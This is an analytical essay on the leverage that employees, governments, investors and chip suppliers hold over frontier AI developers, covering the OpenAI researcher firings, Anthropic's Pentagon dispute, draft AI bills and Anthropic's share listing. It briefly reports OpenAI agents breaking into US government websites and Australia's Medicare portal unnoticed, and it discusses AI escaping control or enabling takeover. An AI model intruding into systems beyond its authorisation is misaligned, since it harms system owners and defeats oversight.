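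OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement that Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described. The company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

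In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the design. Korbak was the contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the July hacking incident. He says OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable, and says board members and executives knew. Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident, reported it within minutes, and had already asked IT to remove her access.

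Wiblin considers OpenAI's reasons weak and probably a pretext, partly because the company gave each researcher a different one in meetings held at the same hour. His suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI says it has unpublished evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

Whichever account is right, OpenAI was willing to lose three well-known researchers when such people were supposed to be almost irreplaceable. A company that couldn't manage without three hundred people can still manage without three. The dismissals may also weaken the leverage employees get from knowing what the company is doing. The three say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and Wang worries that staff won't tell outside auditors what is happening. The three did get some of what they asked for. OpenAI repeated its promise to bring in outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit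 to keeping models' reasoning readable.

### The case for organising soon

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, urged employees of AI companies to organise quickly. He wrote that self-improving AI could start making them obsolete within a year, so they may never have this much leverage again. His argument is step 7 of the leverage objection applied to a single group of workers.

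American labour law would give them some protection even without a recognised union. As Alexander explains it, the rules are roughly these:

- Two or more employees who act together over working conditions are engaging in "concerted activity". Their employer may not fire them for belonging to a group, planning demands or striking over those conditions.
- The employer may hire replacements during a strike, and need not give the strikers their jobs back if the replacements have filled them.
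- Employees may strike over other matters too, but the employer may then fire them.
- If most workers vote for a union in a secret ballot, the employer must bargain in good faith, though it doesn't have to agree to anything. A union of this kind has less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace.

Many safety demands, such as those about whistleblower protection, outside audits and the size of safety teams, also concern working conditions. So does a demand to limit the automation of research, since automation would eliminate researchers' jobs. The danger that AI might kill everyone probably doesn't count as a working condition, because the law treats a general disaster as a workplace matter only if it would harm the workplace more than everything else. By the same reasoning, the law probably wouldn't protect a strike for a worldwide deliberation about values.

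Alexander doesn't think this matters much, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and a company would hesitate to fire dozens of them whatever the law allowed. But that protection depends on good researchers being scarce, and AI might end that scarcity.

An organisation could also ease competitive pressure between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning people can't read, because they expect Anthropic will build one if they don't. Staff at both companies could agree to refuse. Alexander says that negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, although he admits this deal might be borderline legal. It also wouldn't stop Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek from building such a model.

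Researchers have little experience of organised labour. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from it. By contrast, about 14,000 security officers at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike through their union in September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). These officers work for staffing agencies, which can replace a guard much more easily than OpenAI can replace a leading researcher. If AI made researchers easy to replace too, they would be in a similarly weak bargaining position but would have no union to represent them.

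Google's case suggests that having scarce skills may not be enough to protect employees' bargaining power. In 2018 its employees campaigned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. Google agreed not to renew the contract, but the employees gained no lasting say in how it chose its contracts. The organiser JS Tan, interviewed by Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, says that technology companies later began to retaliate against employees who wrote protest letters. When interest rates rose after the pandemic, the companies made mass layoffs.

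### What a strike would cost

Whether staff need to hurry depends on AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If AI could keep research going at 25% of its normal pace without people, a strike by all the staff would reduce the developer's progress by 75% while it lasted. If AI could sustain 90%, the same strike would reduce progress by 10%.

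The last column below uses the four-month lead from the previous section, and assumes that the rival keeps working at full speed.

| Pace AI can sustain alone | Pace lost in a total strike | Progress lost in 30 days | Strike needed to erase a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 22.5 days | About 5 months |
| 50% | 50% | 15 days | 8 months |
| 90% | 10% | 3 days | 40 months |

A real strike would be smaller. If half the staff took part and everyone contributed equally, the losses would be 37.5% in the top row and 5% in the bottom row. The company might then save more in wages than the lost progress was worth.

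Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Neither number measures how fast Anthropic could work without its staff. Writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide what is worth building. People also supervised the work that Claude led, so a strike might stop much of that 26% too. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which makes the ratings harder to trust.

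Other evidence suggests that researchers are still hard to replace. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July, AI agents tackled the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Ramez Naam argued in September that models' scores on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. Epoch AI's index of general capabilities also rose fairly steadily over the two years to September 2026, whereas a sharp acceleration in research might have made it rise faster.

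Alexander's "next year" looks possible but far from certain. The increase from less than 1% to 26% in six months is the best reason to take it seriously, even if the ratings are generous. Organising a year too late would hurt staff more than doing so a year too early. An employer that expects to automate soon also has a reason to prolong negotiations without conceding anything.

The table may underestimate the staff's leverage because it treats research as the sum of separate contributions from people and AI. If every important experiment still needed a person's approval, a strike could stop nearly all research even if AI did 95% of the work. The few employees who gave those approvals would hold most of the leverage. The company could respond by removing the approval step, but that would be dangerous. Employees who care about safety might also hesitate to strike if doing so left powerful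 AI systems unsupervised.

Automation could also reduce what employees know. Someone who designs an experiment understands what it found and can warn others. If AI systems designed and ran most experiments, the remaining staff might see only the summaries those systems wrote.

### Whether employees represent the many

Most people need these employees to use their leverage on everyone's behalf, but there are several reasons to doubt that they would. One is that many of them own shares in their employer. An employee with $20 million of stock loses $2 million if a strike cuts the company's value by a tenth, and might lose far more if a public deliberation restricted how the company used its AI. Wealth makes some employees more able to act, since a researcher who has already made a fortune can afford to resign.

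Employees also disagree with one another. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the debate over unreleased models at both companies. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training halted, according to a summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Six days after Mills's report, news came that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The delay gave the more worried employees part of what they wanted, whether or not they caused it. But if staff can't agree on whether to train the next model, they will find it even harder to agree on what AI should ultimately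 serve.

Employees of frontier AI developers are unelected. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a partner in making policy. Companies now have to consider their top scientists' views when they negotiate with governments, so a few highly paid people in California can obstruct a deal that elected officials want. This isn't democratic control, though people who agree with the researchers may welcome it.

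Staff and the public still share some interests. If a chief executive used AI to take power, the engineers he replaced would be among the first to lose their influence. Staff therefore have a strong personal reason to oppose secret loyalties in AI systems and to want outsiders to see what the company is building. They represent the public much less reliably on how to divide the benefits of AI or whose values should guide it.

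### Whether staff have asked for a value deliberation

In these disputes, employees wanted their chief executive back, a slower pace, less political spending and better oversight, but they never asked for an inclusive deliberation about values. In an earlier letter, from 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading developers called for more transparency and a culture that tolerates criticism, according to The Spokesman-Review. One critic, in CASMI's *The Open Letter*, was disappointed that the signers wrote so much about their own non-disclosure agreements and so little about the dangers to everyone else.

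The nearest demand comes from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which wants groups of non-managers to have "significant ownership" of decisions about whether and how their parts of the company use AI. That would give employees, but not the public, a say. Other groups do ask for a public voice, but they don't have researchers' labour to withhold. For example, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says in its *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate* that the public should help decide whether and under what conditions people use the technology.

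Staff may have ignored the question of who should shape the next thousand years because it seems remote. An employee who thinks the next model might escape its controls will probably demand an audit first. Colleagues with very different politics can also agree on an audit more easily than on who should take part in a deliberation about the future. Employees could still ask for something modest, such as a written commitment that the company won't settle these questions alone, and negotiate for it alongside audits and whistleblower protections. A company that still depended on them for most of its research would have a strong reason to listen.

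## Governments' power over AI developers

A frontier developer that could operate without its staff would still have to obey its government. The table lists what a government can do to a developer, what each power requires, and how a large AI lead would weaken that power.

| Power | What the government needs | Effect of a large AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| License models before training or release | Experts who can judge them | Officials may not be able to tell what a model can do |
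| Fine the company | Evidence, and a fine large enough to matter | The lead may be worth more than any fine |
| Halt training or use | Early warning and access to data centres | The dangerous step may be over before the order arrives |
| Buy, with conditions attached | A budget the company wants | The company may have better uses for its AI |
| Refuse to buy | Another supplier | No other supplier may come close |
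| Compel the company to supply its AI | Courts and cooperative engineers | Only the company knows whether it has handed over its best system |
| Prosecute executives | Evidence and time for a trial | AI may change completely before the verdict |
| Take the company over | Force, and people who can run it | The AI may obey only the old managers |

Governments already lack information about AI developers. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions, which researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026). A regulator that relied on OpenAI's own reports would have missed them too. The problem may get worse, because oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful, according to Nat Purser, whose organisation wants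 audits for all frontier developers (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Governments are also slow. In 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of these developers, took seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a bill before Congress, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast. If the amount of useful work a developer's AI could do doubled every month, it would triple in seven weeks. Most bills that reach Congress also never become law.

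Force is probably the last advantage a government would lose over AI developers. As long as police can cut the power to a data centre, a company has to obey officials, even those who don't understand its models. But a company with a decisive capability advantage could stop the police from cutting the power.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

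In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. According to press reports at the time, Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to do defence work, to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

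Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 6 March the department ordered its offices to stop using Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department also barred contractors from using them in their work for it.

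The contract was worth little to Anthropic, which by September was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. The company was more worried about its other customers. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Anthropic told a court its business partners were rethinking their contracts. *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (Tokmakov, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind rallied behind Anthropic when it sued in March. Their employers were rivals that might have taken over the contract, so staff at different companies can evidently support each other on how governments use AI.

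Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the results differed:

- **California.** In March Judge Rita Lin suspended the supply-chain label and an order that all federal agencies stop using Claude. The department could still choose another supplier, as Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. On 27 August she set the label aside. The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not one.
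- **Washington.** On 25 September an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when the department needed it. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The two rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider restrictions remained struck down.

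The government did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits, but it showed other suppliers what might happen if they refused. After the ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the armed forces. But Anthropic was defending limits that would have made it harder for a government to use AI against its own voters, and the state was using its leverage to remove that protection for the public.

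### Two models offline in June

In June 2026 the government also halted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by ordering the company to get approval before any foreign national used them. Officials cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The company added that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after officials lifted the order (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

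Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous model, so officials used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that the officials had effectively shut the models down without public explanation.

The order shows that a government can act within days. It worked because Anthropic needed customers and wasn't willing to break the law. A developer that used its best model only for research, with only American staff, might have been able to carry on.

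### Conditions on OpenAI and fines in Europe

State governments got more lasting terms from OpenAI in 2025. It wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop the change. In October they let it go ahead on conditions that included these:

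- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
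- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Jennings and Bonta had leverage because OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money more easily. They have less now that it has gone through. They can still sue if OpenAI breaks the conditions, but they have to find out first, and being told about governance changes won't show them what its unreleased models can do. The two boards can also still share most of their members.

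The European Union's power over AI developers comes from controlling access to its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and tell a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

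A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion. If breaking the rules gave it a lead worth €10 billion, it would still profit even if it were certain to be caught. Losing its European customers would be a bigger loss, but only while it needed customers. The Act's rules mainly apply to models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that kept its best AI for internal use could probably avoid much of this pressure.

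### A voluntary accord and a draft bill

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has no legal force, names no government auditor and sets no common testing method. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

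Less than three weeks later, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The table compares it with the accord and with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July.

| | Accord | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
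|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding if passed | Binding if passed |
| Outside evaluators | Companies choose them | Companies choose and pay them from a federal register | The government licenses them |
| Who can order a halt | Nobody | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| State AI laws | Unaffected | Overrides many on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Overrides less |

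Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would find it hard to get a halt. It would have to show an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that makes these worse, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The department would also have to explain why nothing less restrictive would work. According to Wiblin, the judge would owe no deference to the department's view, and each order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its whole case again.

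To hold a model back for a year, the department would therefore have to win nine times. If it had a 90% chance each time and the results were independent, its chance of winning all nine would be below 40%. A judge who had been persuaded once would probably be easier to persuade again, so the true odds would be better. But the developer could stay ready to restart as soon as the department lost.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes two views of the draft. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, thought that passing it would leave people less protected than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable". Bullock also suggested a reason for making a halt difficult: if it were easy, a president who disliked a particular company could abuse it. Something like this had happened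 to Anthropic twice in the previous eight months.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the company's draft bill on 18 October in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He agreed it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law. He promised to make clearer which powers states would keep, and said the government would still have its national security powers and export controls. Mowshowitz called it a big improvement that the draft would let a court stop a company's internal use of a model. Wiblin noted that Anthropic's promised changes still wouldn't let states halt a model themselves.

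An obedient AI system might give one company a decisive lead without involving a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control. The draft would then give the department no grounds to ask for a halt, even if everyone else were about to lose their bargaining power.

### When the government becomes the holder

Some of the powers in the first table, such as fines and halts, stop a developer without giving its AI to anyone else. But a government that compels a company to supply its AI, or takes the company over, gets the AI itself. If the AI is good enough, the government may become the holder that the objection warns about. Stead and Hobbs list seizing control of AI systems by policy, force or coercion as one way someone could gain a large advantage almost instantly.

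Wiblin thinks control of AI companies is most dangerous when it belongs to the people who already control the US military and intelligence services. He would rather leave some regulation to states such as California, which have no comparable forces. He also suggests letting state attorneys general ask the Washington court for a halt, so that the decision would not depend on one member of the president's cabinet.

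His proposals suggest making it easier to halt a developer than to take one over. If any of several bodies can order a halt, one captured or timid official can't leave the developer unchecked, and if a takeover needs several bodies to agree, one official can't seize it. Under this arrangement, some halts will be mistaken or political, as Anthropic says the one in June was. But a mistaken halt can usually be reversed, which may not be true of a mistaken takeover.

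A government's leverage over AI developers protects the public only as long as the public has leverage over the government. The public could lose that leverage if the government took over the developers' AI and used it to replace its soldiers and officials.

### Washington, Beijing and Canberra

In a democracy with frontier AI developers, courts, voters and legislatures can check both the companies and the government. US courts ruled against the administration in one Anthropic case and for it in the other. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress that month, and that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. They expect that states may act sooner than Congress, whose bills Trump can veto. These checks are slow, but they give people outside the companies and the White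 House some say.

An autocracy can restrain its companies faster than a democracy can. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin, and less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. A Chinese AI developer is therefore unlikely to escape the state's control. But Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who exercise that control, so the state's leverage over companies gives most people very little bargaining power.

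Countries without a frontier developer have even less bargaining power. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia can prosecute crimes or ban a product at home, but it needs American help to inspect an American company's models or stop their training.

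Countries that rely on a foreign AI developer also depend on that developer's home government. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers in allied countries lost access too, and their governments had no part in the decision. Countries can gain bargaining power by acting together, as EU members do when they threaten to close their shared market. A few also have bargaining power because they supply something that every AI developer needs. But most have neither a large market nor an essential input, and most of the world's people live outside the countries that build frontier AI.

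### Whether a company could outgrow its government

The argument that governments will stay in charge starts with their physical control over data centres, which are large, easy to find and dependent on the power grid. The June order took effect quickly although Anthropic disagreed with it, and rival companies might have been glad to take its customers. A government can also see a company becoming too powerful and act in time, which is why rule by company leaders alone was fairly unlikely in the November estimates.

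The other view is that a company could resist a government without defeating its army if using force against the company would do the government too much harm. Stead and Hobbs describe a company that dictates terms and resists regulation because governments and industries can't do without its AI. The Department of War gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests that even early dependence takes time to undo.

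The longer a government needs to switch AI suppliers, the more a supplier can demand from it. Suppose, hypothetically, that losing a supplier's AI costs a department $50 million a month until it has switched to another. If switching takes six months, the supplier can demand concessions worth up to $300 million before leaving becomes cheaper for the department. If it takes five years, the limit is $3 billion. If the government can switch overnight, the supplier has almost no leverage.

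Whether an AI company can become too powerful for a government to control depends largely on competition and on what the government does while it still has a choice. This is unlikely to happen if the government keeps several suppliers and knows what their unreleased models can do. It is more likely if the government has moved its army, tax office and courts onto that one company's systems. The government would still have the legal right to take over the company, but doing so might leave the state unable to function.

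### What governments have asked for

In these disputes, governments used their leverage to seek military access, security, safety and the protection of charitable assets. None demanded a deliberation about which values AI should serve. The attorneys general came closest to addressing AI's purpose when they required OpenAI's directors to put its mission ahead of profit on safety matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but the board decides what counts as a benefit, and the public has no seat on it.

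According to Mowshowitz, eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid models capable of improving themselves until the company can ensure that the models will be "aligned with human values". A judge who granted this request would have to decide what that phrase meant. If the judge treated it as a technical test of whether models do what people intend, the ruling would not settle whose values the models should serve.

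In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. The statistician Will Fithian wants an international halt to the training of new frontier models so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". During a halt, people would keep the leverage they need to insist on that deliberation, though the halt would not guarantee it.

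Officials have reasons not to demand a worldwide deliberation on the long-run purpose of AI. It would give foreigners a say and might overrule the government that demanded it. Politicians may also prefer safety rules and military contracts because these bring results within their term of office. Still, the 2025 conditions on OpenAI show that a regulator can write purposes and procedures into a developer's governance when the developer needs its permission. A regulator in the same position could require a developer to leave decisions about the long-run purpose of its AI to a process that includes people outside the company and its home country.

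## Investors and compute suppliers

Even without government interference, a developer has to pay for computing. Frontier models cost billions of dollars before they earn anything, so developers have mostly relied on investors to cover the cost. Suppose a developer has $6 billion and spends $3 billion a year more than it earns. It has two years to find more money, and a funder can ask for more in return as that time runs out. The funder loses this leverage if others are competing to invest, or if the company's revenue catches up with its costs.

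Funders have mainly used their leverage to protect their returns. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but could halve that amount if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. The deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept the attorneys general's conditions. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $30 billion dependent on milestones (Nolan, 2026). Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

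Anthropic's need for investors has fallen quickly. In 2024 it spent $2.8 billion more than it took in, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). At the end of June 2026 it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter was small compared with that reserve. A funder who threatened to withdraw in 2026 could have slowed Anthropic's expansion but probably couldn't have ruined the company.

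In November 2026, OpenAI was still raising money privately, reportedly at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and expected to go public as early as 2027 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Private investors who want to attach conditions to their money may have few chances left.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven of its suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. The public offering was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion offering in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

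The investors got very little control in return. Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
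| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Nvidia | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Before the IPO, outside investors with preferred shares could choose one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic took in about $118 billion, but its investors now have less say than before because they can't elect anyone the founders oppose.

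The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial stake in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they could appoint directors who would.

Of all the bodies in these companies, the Trust seems to come closest to representing the public. But the trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than one for AI safety. The public can't make the trustees demand a value deliberation, or replace them if they don't.

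Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to do so. In a listed company of this kind, a shareholder needs at least $2 million of shares to sue. A campaign group could qualify by buying about 24,000 Anthropic shares. It would probably lose the suit, because Delaware courts accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

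The National reported that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless for racing to build AI that improves itself. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged people to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares. The company then sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on the first day of trading. Investors who refuse to buy have little leverage when others want the same shares.

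Going public made Anthropic less dependent on any one funder, but by September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its cash in June and the money from the share sales total about $249 billion, or 28% of that. The rest has to come mainly from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, while Anthropic owes much of the computing bill however little it uses. If enough customers left together, they could therefore hurt Anthropic more quickly than shareholders could.

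### Musk's votes and Microsoft's contract

Musk kept about 85% of the votes when SpaceX went public, and only a vote of the share class he controls can remove him. Ordinary shareholders also had to give up their right to bring class actions. In an opinion piece for Hindustan Times, the publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly argues that Musk has used the stock market to raise enormous sums without having to answer to the investors who provide them. O'Reilly thinks lenders may still restrain him, because his plans are so expensive. Anthropic spreads control more widely than SpaceX, among seven founders and a trust, but public shareholders can't outvote the people in charge of either company.

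Microsoft has had more influence over OpenAI through its contracts than through votes. It first invested in 2019, in a deal that gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The exclusion was meant to stop an investor from controlling AGI. It also gave OpenAI leverage, since declaring that it had built AGI would have cut Microsoft off from everything OpenAI built afterwards.

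Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms of their partnership in October 2025. An independent panel would now have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies thus negotiated away a clause meant to limit an investor's rights over the most powerful AI before it ever applied, and the public had no part in the negotiation.

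Microsoft has also reduced its dependence on OpenAI. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025).

The table shows what investors could still do if they objected to a developer's plans.

| Investor | Could withhold or block | Could not block |
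|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public shareholders | New money, by refusing to buy more shares | Anything the founders vote for, or the Trust's choice of directors |
| Google and Amazon, in Anthropic | Further investment and new computing contracts | Board decisions |
| SpaceX's public shareholders | New money | Anything Musk votes for |
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | New computing contracts, and uses of its licensed technology that break the contract | The OpenAI Foundation's choice of directors |

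Votes matter less than they seem to in this table. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, yet its offer to hire the whole staff helped defeat the directors. As compute suppliers, Google and Amazon could put more pressure on Anthropic than most shareholders could by voting, however many votes they held.

### The chip supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture chips that Nvidia and others design. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power.

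The times below are rough estimates.

| Chokepoint | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Years for new machines, months for parts and repairs | The Dutch government, often under American pressure |
| Manufacturing | Mainly TSMC | Several months, as chips already in production run out | Taiwan, or the US through export rules |
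| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Weeks or months, as deliveries stop | The US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months, as stocks run down | South Korea or the US |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms | Minutes | The US government or a court |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Minutes, or longer with generators on site | Local and national governments |

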